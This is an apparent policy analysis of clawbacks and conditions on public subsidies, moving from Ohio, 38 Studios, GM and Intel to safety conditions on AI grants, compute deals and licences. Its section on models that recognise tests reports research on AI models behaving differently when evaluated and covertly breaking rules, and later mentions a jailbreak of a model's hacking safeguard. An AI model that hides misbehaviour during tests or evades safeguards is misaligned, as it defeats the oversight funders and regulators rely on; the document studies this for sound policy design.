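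Officials in Ohio evidently prefer cutting future benefits to reclaiming past ones. This can be a reasonable response to a company that fell slightly short, and most of the directors Peters surveyed in 1993 wanted to allow for business risk. But cutting future benefits does little to a company that has closed. In *Nearly two-thirds of companies that got incentives from Ohio didn't deliver* (Kasler, 2026), Auditor Keith Faber said that the department may have renegotiated some deals as circumstances changed, but that companies still had to meet the terms they had agreed to.

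Elsewhere the public can't judge how well clawbacks work. Tennessee has tried to recover grants dozens of times, but when The Center Square asked for details, the state did not name the companies or say how much it had recovered.

Some governments lost their money because they drafted the agreement poorly. Weber and Santacroce (2007), in *The Ideal Deal*, describe how Duluth, Minnesota, issued $10 million in bonds to help a company buy and modernise a tool factory. When the company began moving equipment out, the city sued and lost because the final contract contained no employment levels. In Michigan, Ypsilanti lost a similar case against General Motors (GM) after an appeals court treated the company's public statements as hopes rather than promises.

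Roanoke, Virginia, had a clear contract with First Union National Bank, which drew $326,000 to train staff and then created no jobs. The bank repaid what it owed, but under the contract it owed only $400 for each job it failed to create, so missing all 200 new jobs would have cost it $80,000.

Even a detailed law can leave unclear what a company must repay. After the computer maker Dell announced in 2009 that it would close its North Carolina plant, it repaid about $27.5 million but kept an estimated $6 million in tax credits. According to Good Jobs First, Dell argued that it had earned the credits by meeting job targets in earlier years, and the law, which legislators had passed hastily under pressure from Dell, did not settle the point.

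### 38 Studios and General Motors

In 2010 Rhode Island guaranteed $75 million of borrowing by 38 Studios, a video-game company led by the former baseball player Curt Schilling. Schilling promised 450 jobs, but the company went bankrupt two years later. The state faced about $88 million in bond payments, including interest.

A clawback against 38 Studios would have been worthless, so the state's development agency sued the people and firms that had helped arrange the deal. The Rhode Island Commerce Corporation put the total settlements at about $61 million. Two banks, Wells Fargo and Barclays, agreed to pay $25.6 million, and the state's own financial adviser agreed to pay $16 million. Schilling, three other defendants and their insurer contributed only $2.5 million. Just over $11 million of the total went on legal fees and other costs, according to The Public's Radio. The state recovered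 a substantial sum because solvent advisers shared the blame, and few funders can count on that.

GM could afford to repay the $60.3 million in tax credits that Ohio had given it for its Lordstown car plant. In return for the credits, GM had promised to operate the plant through 2028 and keep 3,700 jobs through 2040, according to the Ohio Attorney General's *Yost Demands General Motors Pay Back $60 Million*. GM closed the plant in 2019, blaming falling demand for small cars.

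Development officials recommended full repayment, but the governor was reluctant to press for it. After journalists reported the breach and the attorney general demanded all the money, the state settled in September 2020. ProPublica's *Ohio Just Ordered GM to Repay $28 Million in Tax Breaks* reports that GM agreed to repay $28 million and spend another $12 million on education, training and infrastructure in the area. LeRoy called it the largest clawback he knew of.

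On the same day, Ohio awarded GM's new battery plant in Lordstown a tax credit worth an estimated $13.8 million over 15 years. LeRoy argued in The Business Journal's *Incentives Watchdog Says GM Should Pay More* that this would offset the $12 million. The credit did pay for something new, since the plant had to create 1,000 jobs, but the prospect of those jobs also gave GM bargaining power. The state recovered 46% of its money from a company that could have repaid everything. However, GM had run the old plant for about ten years after the credits began, so a partial repayment was not obviously too lenient.

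### The chip subsidies and Intel

The American government gave itself much stronger rights when it began subsidising semiconductor factories under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. A Commerce Department rule of September 2023 details the Act's two clawbacks. Under the technology clawback, a company must repay its whole award if it knowingly takes part in joint research or technology licensing with a "foreign entity of concern" on technology that raises national security concerns. The expansion clawback restricts companies from adding chip-making capacity in China and a few other countries for ten years, with exceptions for older kinds of chip.

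Both conditions cover actions that usually leave contracts or buildings behind, so the conditions are easier to check than a promise to strengthen the American chip industry. The word "knowingly" makes the technology clawback harder to enforce, because the government also has to prove what the company knew.

For the factories themselves, the department tied payments to construction and production milestones. In November 2024 it awarded Intel up to $7.86 billion on these terms. Intel had received $2.2 billion by August 2025, when the Trump administration renegotiated the deal. Under the new agreement, which Intel announced on 22 August, the government would pay $8.9 billion for 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, or about 9.9% of the company. The money would come from $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS grants and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military.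 Intel also said that the clawback and profit-sharing terms attached to the first $2.2 billion would end.

Intel's later filing shows that the amended contract removed the project milestones and that Intel received the $5.7 billion within days. The government put 158.7 million of the shares in escrow until it paid the Secure Enclave money. The contract kept some restrictions, including limits on using the funds for dividends or share buybacks and on expanding in certain countries.

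Unlike a grant, shares give taxpayers a return if Intel prospers. But they are a poor replacement for milestones, because their value depends on the whole company's profits and could rise even if Intel cancelled a subsidised factory. The government also received a warrant to buy roughly another 5% of Intel at $20 a share. It can use the warrant only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. This works like a penalty for one breach, and the government can collect it without asking Intel for cash. But the warrant would be worth little if Intel's share price had fallen below $20 by then.

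The agreement can be seen as a waiver, because the government dropped conditions that Intel had not yet met. It can also be seen as pressure on a recipient, because Intel gave up a tenth of its shares for money it could otherwise have earned by reaching milestones. The better description depends on whether Intel would have reached those milestones, and it had been delaying some of its factories. Intel warned investors that other governments might now try to convert their grants into shares.

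### Taking money back without a breach

A funder with the power to enforce its conditions can also use that power for other purposes. Three days after the Intel announcement, the Commerce Department said it was taking back control of up to $7.4 billion from Natcast, a non-profit that the previous administration had chosen to run a national chip research centre. The department argued that the arrangement had been unlawful from the start, so Natcast's performance was irrelevant.

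US federal agencies have ended thousands of research and aid grants since January 2025, often under a regulation that lets them terminate an award that no longer serves "program goals or agency priorities". The rule sensibly lets the government stop paying for work it no longer needs, but it doesn't require the recipient to have breached any condition. The British Alignment Project contract similarly allows a grant to be ended without a breach, on 30 working days' notice.

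Agencies have also occasionally reclaimed money. In February 2025 the Federal Emergency Management Agency withdrew about $80 million from a New York City bank account, a week after paying it to cover the cost of sheltering migrants. The city had to sue to get it back. Holding the money gives a funder an advantage, as with the letters of credit discussed earlier, but here the agency took the money back without first establishing a breach.

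Recipients have had mixed results in court. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the government had illegally cut more than $2 billion in research funding to Harvard University in retaliation for protected speech, and the government appealed. The Supreme Court had made such cases harder to bring a few weeks earlier, when it ruled five to four in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025) that researchers challenging the termination of their grants probably had to go to the Court of Federal Claims. A different majority let their challenge to the underlying policy continue in district court. The Court of Federal Claims can award money but generally cannot order an agency to restore a grant, so a laboratory that has dismissed its staff may win its case and still be unable to resume the work.

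Arbitrary recovery also weakens the conditions a funder does care about. Suppose the funder reclaims the whole award with probability h for reasons unrelated to compliance, and otherwise enforces the condition as before. Complying protects the developer only in the remaining cases, so the deterrence condition becomes

(1 − h)·q·(d − e)·R ≥ S

This condition has the same form as the one for a lenient funder. Taking money from 20% of recipients at random weakens deterrence as much as ignoring 20% of adverse reports, and either one raises the necessary audit rate from 36% to 45%. But arbitrary recovery also costs a compliant developer $2 million on average, so many good applicants would decline the award or ask for more.

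### Data centres and the hold-up problem

The same risk arises when a state offers tax relief to persuade a company to build something it cannot move. The company can choose another state before construction, but once it has built, the state can withdraw the relief and the company may have little choice but to stay. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

Suppose a data centre costs $1 billion to build and would bring in $950 million without tax relief. If the state's promise is certain, relief worth $50 million is enough to persuade the company to build. If the company thinks there is a probability h that the state will withdraw the relief once construction is finished, it builds only when relief of G dollars satisfies

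(1 − h)·G ≥ $50 million

If h is 50%, the state has to offer $100 million. A state that intends to keep its word then pays twice as much as necessary because companies don't trust it.

In 2026 many American states reconsidered their tax breaks for data centres. In April, Broadband Breakfast's *States Reconsider Data Center Tax Incentives* (2026) counted 38 states that offered them, at least nine that had considered repeal that year, and 28 where legislators had introduced bills to reduce or modify them. The main complaints were about cost and electricity demand, and had little to do with companies breaking their promises.

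Ohio's sales-tax exemption cost more than $1.5 billion in 2025, over ten times the original estimate, according to a September 2026 article in the Hindustan Times. The governor stopped accepting new applications in May. New Jersey cancelled the remaining $250 million of a tax credit programme it had approved only two years earlier.

Closing a programme to new applicants does not create a hold-up problem, because companies that have not yet built can go elsewhere. Connecticut, Georgia and Washington proposed phasing out their incentives for future projects only. Some Ohio legislators want to renegotiate existing contracts with Amazon, Meta and Google, which secured exemptions lasting decades. One of them, Tristan Rader, hopes that the threat of new taxes and requirements will make the companies negotiate, which is a hold-up regardless of whether the original deals were good.

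Rader's side has a reasonable complaint, because nobody expected the exemption to become so expensive. A state can protect itself against that by capping the total relief in the contract, so that a company knows about the cap before it builds. The companies also have more bargaining power than the simple example suggests, because they replace their servers every few years and may install the next ones elsewhere if the state breaks its word.

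### Remedies for both failures

Good Jobs First recommends penalties that apply automatically rather than at officials' discretion. This suits conditions that are easy to check, such as keeping a factory open, but it is dangerous when audits are unreliable. In the running example, when only 3.3% of developers are in breach, about seven in ten reported breaches are mistaken, so an automatic clawback would mostly punish honest developers. An automatic pause in payments, followed by a second audit using different evidence, would do less harm.

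Automatic penalties are also limited because, as Dewatripont and Maskin pointed out, the two sides can renegotiate any clause they would both gain from ignoring, even if the contract allows no exceptions. To prevent this, the funder has to give somebody else a say. It would help to require a second funder's consent for any waiver, or to put recovered money into a shared budget for other recipients, who would then have a reason to object to waivers.

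Smaller penalties can deter more than larger ones if officials are more willing to impose them. Suppose a funder would impose a $10 million clawback after only 20% of adverse reports, but a $5 million one after 80%. A developer in breach then faces an expected loss, net of false alarms, of at most 0.2 × 0.55 × 10 = $1.1 million under the larger penalty and 0.8 × 0.55 × 5 = $2.2 million under the smaller one. Only the second exceeds the $2 million the developer saves by breaching. Ohio's preference for reducing credits suggests that officials' willingness depends on how severe the penalty is, although the department may have reserved clawbacks for the worst cases. A funder could begin with a warning and a deadline for correction, then suspend payment, and reclaim money only if the breach continues. The first step makes no sense for a breach that nobody can correct, such as releasing an untested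 model.

Independent adjudication protects against both leniency and misuse, provided the adjudicator decides on recoveries as well as recipients' appeals. Ohio meets this condition only in part. Its separately elected auditor identifies breaches and refers them to the attorney general, but the law reproduced in FindLaw's *Ohio Revised Code* allows but does not require the attorney general to pursue recovery. The adjudicator also has to act quickly, because a decision made after a recipient has closed protects neither side. An award of money alone is of limited use to a research group that needs to keep its staff.

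Publishing decisions is the cheapest of these measures. Under the North Carolina General Assembly's *GS 143B-435.1*, the state's Department of Commerce must publish a catalogue of every clawback in the programmes it runs, update it every six months and report to legislators twice a year. A record of how officials used those clawbacks would be more useful. The federal telecoms regulator's order refusing relief to Savage Communications is a better model, because it explained why another provider had received more time. If the reasons for each waiver and recovery are published, a recipient can show that the funder treated it differently from others in the same position, and a legislature can see which breaches the funder ignored. Agencies may still publish late or vaguely, as many did when states required them to disclose subsidies, so the adjudicator, rather than the office that made the award,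 should publish the decisions.

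## Tying safety commitments to AI grants, computing power and investment

An adjudicator can enforce a condition only if somebody can establish whether the recipient met it. The safety commitments that AI developers make vary widely in how easy they are to verify, and nobody can yet verify some of them.

### What an outsider can check

The easiest commitment to check is a promise to publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities a developer will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Sixteen companies made this promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and anyone can see whether a company has kept it. But outsiders can't see whether staff follow the framework, and the company can rewrite it. OpenAI's version of April 2025, for example, lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A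 funder can attach the current version to the contract and require the company to get the funder's consent before changing it.

When a developer gives evaluators access to a model before release, both sides have a record of when access began and how long it lasted. The contract still has to specify how much access is enough. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days for testing, compared with several months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

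Security controls protect a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to copy the model. An inspector can check access logs and staff vetting, and can hire people to try to break in, though their failure would be weak evidence that the controls could withstand a foreign intelligence service. Companies have good reason not to publish the details of their security, so the funder needs an auditor who keeps them confidential and reports only whether the company met the standard.

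A promised share of computing power is hard to check. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received close to that share. The promise didn't say how much the team would get each year, so OpenAI could have argued that most of the computing power was still to come.

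An auditor would also have trouble finding the right figures. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the AI developer Anthropic treats its computing power as a single shared resource and doesn't disclose the split between training, research and serving customers. It spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. A promise to devote 10% to safety would amount to about $0.9 billion if it covered all of that spending, but about $0.6 billion if it covered only training, research and internal use. An auditor could use logs to see which team ran each job, but not whether the job was safety research. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. A funder could avoid many of these problems by requiring the developer to give a fixed number of GPU hours to named outside researchers.

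Nobody, including the developer, can fully verify that a model is safe. If a model passes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate is probably below 0.3%. But at a rate of 0.3%, a model that handles 100 million requests a day would fail on 300,000 of them. The 0.3% bound also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

### Models that recognise tests

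That assumption has become doubtful. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked AI models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, using 1,000 examples from 61 datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

Models also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research trained models not to break rules covertly. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and the study found causal evidence that this awareness reduces covert actions. Covert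 actions may therefore fall less in real use than they did in the tests.

Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 described an evaluation by Apollo, which had access to an early version of the model before release. Apollo saw no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. A developer can therefore fully meet a condition to give evaluators access, and the funder may still learn little.

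Suppose a funder made its $10 million grant conditional on the model being safe, and reclaimed the money if a test exposed dangerous behaviour. If the model recognises a share a of the tests and behaves well in those, the detection rate falls from d to

(1 − a)·d

The table uses the running example's figures and assumes that 10% of models are dangerous.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Detection rate | Lowest audit rate that deters | Chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous |
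|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 36% | 4.5% |
| 25% | 45% | 50% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 30% | 80% | 7.6% |
| 75% | 15% | None | 9.0% |

Once the model recognises more than about 58% of tests, the clawback fails at any audit rate. Repeating the test may not help much, because a model that recognises one artificial scenario will probably recognise similar ones. The developer may also not know that its model is dangerous, and a penalty can't deter a breach the developer is unaware of.

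In the running example, the condition requires only that a test takes place. The detection rate stays at 60% even if the model detects that it is being tested, because the auditors look for records, not dangerous behaviour. But the test that the funder is paying for becomes less informative. Evaluators can build more realistic tests or examine the model's internal workings. When Anthropic suppressed internal signals linked to test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour increased in some tests. An outside evaluator can use this method only if the contract gives it access to the model's internal workings.

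### How companies kept their voluntary promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting on models' limits. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

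A company could score zero and still have security, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence of it. Even so, a company that discloses nothing has given a funder no grounds for payment. The low scores are also weak evidence of how companies would act under contract, since they risked no money by breaking these promises.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with AI risks, published a broader scorecard in December 2025. Its expert panel graded eight companies using public evidence and survey answers. The highest overall grade was C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent loss of control over very capable systems. Expert grades cover matters that a checklist would miss, but a court would probably struggle to decide whether a company deserved a C or a D. The grades are therefore better for choosing recipients than for triggering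 a clawback.

### The right to reclaim computing power

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1, a data centre owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Musk wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity (Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). The press release did not include this condition. It was unclear whether the contract did (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*).

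SpaceX's stock-market filing two weeks later described a different right. The passage quoted by Willison (2026) sets a price of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and lets either party leave on 90 days' notice. It does not mention harm. Musk then described the deal as a 180-day lease with a 90-day notice period afterwards. The filing did not mention the 180 days, according to the Reuters report in The Standard. SpaceX also left the agreements out of its filings and, as Collins (2026) notes in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, cited the 90-day exit as the reason.

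The two companies later enlarged the deal. Anthropic's October filing put the cost at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, and at up to $120.5 billion in total. Neither side can cancel during the initial periods, which end in January and March 2027, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). After that, either side can leave on 90 days' notice.

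A right to leave without giving a reason is much easier to use than the one Musk described, because SpaceX would not have to prove harm. But it is a poor safety condition, because Anthropic could lose the computing power even if it complied with a safety standard. Musk said SpaceX might need the capacity back if computing power became scarce, and SpaceX has a competing model, Grok. Willison assumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm and called this a new supply risk for Anthropic.

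Ninety days is also a long time to leave a dangerous model running, and SpaceX could not use the exit before January 2027. To handle an emergency, the contract would need a separate right to suspend service immediately, a definition of what counts as an emergency, and a quick decision by someone other than a competitor.

SpaceX might not want to use such a right anyway. *SpaceX-Aktie vor Mega-Rally*, *SpaceX-Aktie vor Mega-Rally*

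An article on the German finance site finanzen.net cites an analyst's estimate that Anthropic's payments would equal 25% to 28% of SpaceX's forecast revenue for the first quarter of 2027. Reclaiming the capacity would cost SpaceX little if it could quickly find another tenant. Otherwise, the threat to reclaim it would suffer from the commitment problem.

Other suppliers have limited their own right to cancel. Infobae reports that Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable except for serious breaches that go uncorrected. A safety condition in such a contract would have to define what counts as a serious breach. Investors already write detailed conditions when revenue is at stake. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets.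 An investor could similarly release money after a model passes a safety test, but it would have less reason to, because much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on other people.

### Proposals for public support

Governments have more reason to care about that harm. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, wants Congress to attach conditions to all federal support for data centres. Its proposal, *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI*, calls for automatic clawbacks in proportion to the breach. Agencies would check compliance against independent data, such as unemployment insurance wage records for jobs and audited utility invoices for electricity costs. A company's own statement would not count as proof. Repeated breaches would end the support, trigger repayment with interest and bar the company from future awards.

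The proposal also applies limits and penalties to the parent company and all its subsidiaries together, which would stop a rich company from taking the money through a subsidiary with no assets. Automatic recovery is reasonable here because wage records and invoices are fairly accurate. The earlier example of a developer that skips a quarter of its test shows why proportional repayment is riskier.

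These conditions cover jobs, energy, water and pollution, but not the safety of the models trained in the data centres. Extending them to safety would require data that, like wage records, somebody else already collects for another purpose. For computing power, the closest equivalent is cloud providers' logs. For tests before release, the funder would have to create the record by having evaluators report directly to it.

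The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, advised the White House in 2025 to set up "Special Compute Zones" for AI data centres of at least five gigawatts. The government would speed up their permits and help to finance new power plants. In return, companies would have to protect their models against hackers working for foreign states. IFP argues that developers underinvest in security because any company that spends heavily on it risks falling behind its rivals. Faster construction would compensate companies for the time and money they spend on security.

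IFP would start from existing government standards for protecting sensitive data, cloud services and encryption. Inspectors already know how to check these, but IFP concedes that the standards don't fully cover AI data centres or the most sophisticated attackers, so it also wants the government to help with security design, staff screening and trial break-ins.

A permit granted a year early in exchange for safety commitments is worth a lot to the company, but the government cannot take the year back once the data centre is running. It could instead approve construction in stages, which would work like a holdback. At a five-gigawatt site, for example, it could approve each further gigawatt only if the part already in use passes inspection. After the last stage, the government would need another sanction, such as a daily fine or the power to suspend operation.

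### A donor without a written contract

Musk also tried to enforce conditions on money he had given away. He donated $38 million to OpenAI in its early years, when it was a non-profit. In 2024 he sued, arguing that its leaders had breached a charitable trust (a legal duty to use donated money for the donor's stated charitable purpose) by building a for-profit business. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's non-profit foundation. That is almost 4,000 times his donation, which is the most an ordinary clawback could have recovered.

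Musk had no written contract. When the judge asked why, his lawyer said the relationship between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been "built on trust", according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's lawyers said the money came without conditions. In 2025 the judge refused to block OpenAI's conversion before trial, partly because she considered it "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports.

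Musk had three years to sue over a breach of trust. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations stopped in 2017 and that it set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was complete, or that he learned of it, only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI removed its cap on investors' profits, according to the Daily Journal. In May 2026 an advisory jury took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Musk's lawyers said they would appeal. By mid-August they had not done so, and the competition claims in the case were still open, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*.

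A written condition would have settled whether the money came with conditions, but the funder could still have lost its claim by waiting too long to sue. Close monitoring may make the time limit for suing start earlier, because the funder learns of a breach sooner. If the funder then waits too long, it can lose the right to sue. The contract should therefore require a new signed statement of compliance every year, so that a false one probably counts as a new breach. The funder can also ask the recipient to agree in writing to pause the time limit while they negotiate.

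### Safety conditions on biological research

The nearest public model for safety conditions on research money comes from biology. In May 2025 President Trump signed an order on "dangerous gain-of-function research", which could make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible. It halted federal funding for some of this work abroad and paused it in the United States until the White House had written a new policy.

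The order also told agencies to put four terms into their life-science grants and contracts:

- The recipient agrees that complying with the order is material to the government's decision to pay.
- The recipient certifies that it doesn't take part in or fund dangerous research of this kind in foreign countries.
- The government may treat a breach by a researcher as a breach by the researcher's employer.
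- A breach may lead to immediate loss of the grant and up to five years without federal life-science funding.

The first term supports a later claim under the False Claims Act, although a court may still decide for itself whether the condition mattered. Under the last two, a recipient could lose far more than the grant. A university that receives $300 million a year could lose $1.5 billion over a breach in a $1 million project, which gives it a strong reason to supervise its laboratories. Officials may hesitate to impose such a severe penalty, and a mistaken finding would be very expensive.

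Deciding what the order covers has been difficult. NIH asked grant holders to identify affected projects by the end of June 2025, and in July it suspended dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. The order covers work that makes an agent resistant to useful drugs, if that work could have serious consequences for society. Researchers who study how resistance arises could therefore find it hard to tell whether their work is covered. The replacement policy was due within 120 days, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without one.

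An AI funder could copy the materiality clause and the loss of future awards, but it should first define the forbidden conduct. The term "dangerous capability research" would be at least as vague as the biological term, and it could cover safety testing, because evaluators have to elicit dangerous abilities to test for them. Fewer honest researchers would stop useful work if the funder listed the covered tests and gave quick advance rulings on doubtful projects.

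### Comparing audits, fines and subsidies

Funders can also change what safety costs a company. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. Accidents, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, lose the agencies money or damage their reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for more safety training, which makes accidents rarer.

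If the agencies do some of this training themselves, each one raises the total amount of safety training behind its chatbot to

k = (β·b·A/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here b is the cost of accidents that more training would prevent, λ is the price of a unit of training data, A is the effect of an agency's costs on its profits, and β measures how quickly accidents fall as training increases. A fine for accidents raises b, and a subsidy lowers λ. If β is 1, doubling b or halving λ increases training by about 41%. Fines reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI, while subsidies raise profits at the public's expense.

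An audit that enforces a minimum level of safety changes nothing if the minimum is below what companies would choose anyway. A higher minimum increases safety but lowers profits, and a very strict one may drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy finds that competition generally pushes the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may invest too little because it can't charge for the full benefit to its customers, which is a reason to subsidise it.

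The model leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement, so it does not address whether a funder could detect a breach or collect a penalty. But a subsidy for compliance also makes enforcement easier. If the funder in the running example paid $1 million of the testing costs directly to the evaluators, skipping the test would save the developer only $1 million, and the required audit rate would fall from 36% to 18%.

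### Terms for the $10 million grant

The following terms suit a funder that isn't sure whether the developer could repay the money.

| Term | Draft |
|---|---|
| Condition | Before supplying the model to anyone outside the company, the developer gives independent evaluators eight weeks' access to the version it will release, including its internal workings. A substantially more capable version needs a new test. |
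| Evidence | The evaluators send the funder their report and a digital fingerprint of the model. A senior executive certifies that the released version is the tested one. |
| Checker | The funder draws the evaluators by lot from an approved list and pays them from a fund into which the developer has paid in advance. A separate auditor inspects every developer just before release. |
| Holdback | $4 million stays in escrow until 30 days after release. The developer can have it earlier by providing a letter of credit for the same amount. |
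| Clawback | If the auditor finds before release that the developer skipped the test, it loses $1.9 million and receives the rest after running the test. If it releases the model untested, it loses the $4 million and repays the other $6 million with interest. Liability ends a year after release. |
| Appeal | An independent expert decides within 30 days and publishes the reasons. Disputed money stays in escrow. |

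A developer caught before release loses about $3.9 million, because it pays the $1.9 million penalty and still has to run the $2 million test. If appeals overturn four in five false alarms but also one in ten correct findings, the detection rate falls from 60% to 54% and the false alarm rate from 5% to 1%. The expected loss from a breach, net of false alarms, is then 0.53 × 3.9 = $2.07 million, just above the $2 million saved by skipping the test. Without appeals it would be $2.15 million, so a good appeal process weakens deterrence only slightly. It also cuts a compliant developer's average loss from false alarms from as much as $195,000 to $39,000.

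The margin is thin, but these figures overstate what the developer would save by skipping the test. It would save less than $2 million because it has already paid the evaluators' fees. A developer that can get a letter of credit at 2% would pay $80,000 for it instead of $720,000 in interest.

The contract pays for a test, whatever the result. If the money depended on a clean report, the developer would have a reason to train its model to pass, which could make the model better at recognising tests without making it safer. However, a developer can collect the full grant even if the test reveals serious dangers. The funder could require the developer to share the findings with the government before release, but a grant of this size would give the funder little power to stop the release.

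### Developers far richer than the grant

The same terms would hardly affect one of the largest developers. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and similar assets, according to the finanzen.net article, and its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was running at about $46 billion a year, or $10 million about every two hours.

Such a company can easily repay a clawback, but the saving from a breach grows with the company while the grant stays the same. Suppose a new model would raise revenue by 10% from $46 billion, and the company keeps 66 cents of each extra dollar after the costs of serving and finding customers. Each day of delay would then cost it about $8.3 million, so skipping a test that delays release by two weeks would save about $116 million. Even if an audit were certain, the funder would need about $212 million at stake to deter a breach, and the company could turn down the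 grant.

Small grants can still work for small developers, and a large company may comply to protect its reputation. But to put strong pressure on a rich developer, a funder has to control something the developer can't easily buy elsewhere. Anthropic has told investors that customer demand exceeds its computing power and that failing to secure enough is a significant risk. The capacity it rents from SpaceX costs about 310 times the grant every month, so a supplier threatening to withdraw it would have far more influence than a funder reclaiming $10 million.

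## Tying safety commitments to AI licences

A government can license a model on condition that the developer keeps certain safety commitments. Even the richest developer needs the licence, because it can't get legal permission elsewhere. If the developer breaks its commitments, the government can suspend or revoke the licence or fine the developer, but it can't claw back money because it hasn't paid any.

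### What a developer stands to lose

The deterrence condition still applies, with the cost of a suspension in place of the recoverable amount. Unlike a grant, that cost grows with the company. The developer in the earlier example, with revenue of $46 billion a year, would save about $116 million by skipping a two-week test. Suspending all its services would cost it about $83 million a day in lost profit. If an audit is certain, a suspension of two and a half days is enough to deter the breach. At an audit rate of 36%, the suspension must last about a week.

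A large stake also makes mistakes expensive. With the running example's false alarm rate of 5%, a 30-day suspension would cost a compliant developer $125 million on average if an audit were certain, more than the test costs. A two-and-a-half-day suspension would cost it about $11 million. Long suspensions also hurt customers who have built their work around the model, so officials may hesitate to order one. Short suspensions that grow longer if the breach continues are fairer, and developers are more likely to believe that officials will impose them.

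Revoking a licence works only if the developer still controls the model. A company can switch off a model that runs in its own data centres, but nobody can recall published weights once others have copied them. A government that licenses the release of weights therefore has to do all its checking before the release.

### The Anthropic episode

In June 2026 the American government imposed a licence on two models that were already in use, although it had just chosen a voluntary approach. President Trump's executive order of 2 June asked developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before other partners received them. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

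On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards against use in hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, The Straits Times, 2026).

Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night.

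Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. The government had also told Anthropic about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguard that stopped Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, the administration said that Amazon had raised the problem and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

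Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It called the order a disproportionate response to a narrow weakness in a product with hundreds of millions of users, and argued that the same standard would stop nearly every new model in the industry. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

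On 26 June Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign staff, while Fable 5 remained restricted. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. On 30 June the department withdrew the licence requirement for both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick said the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

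### How well the licence worked

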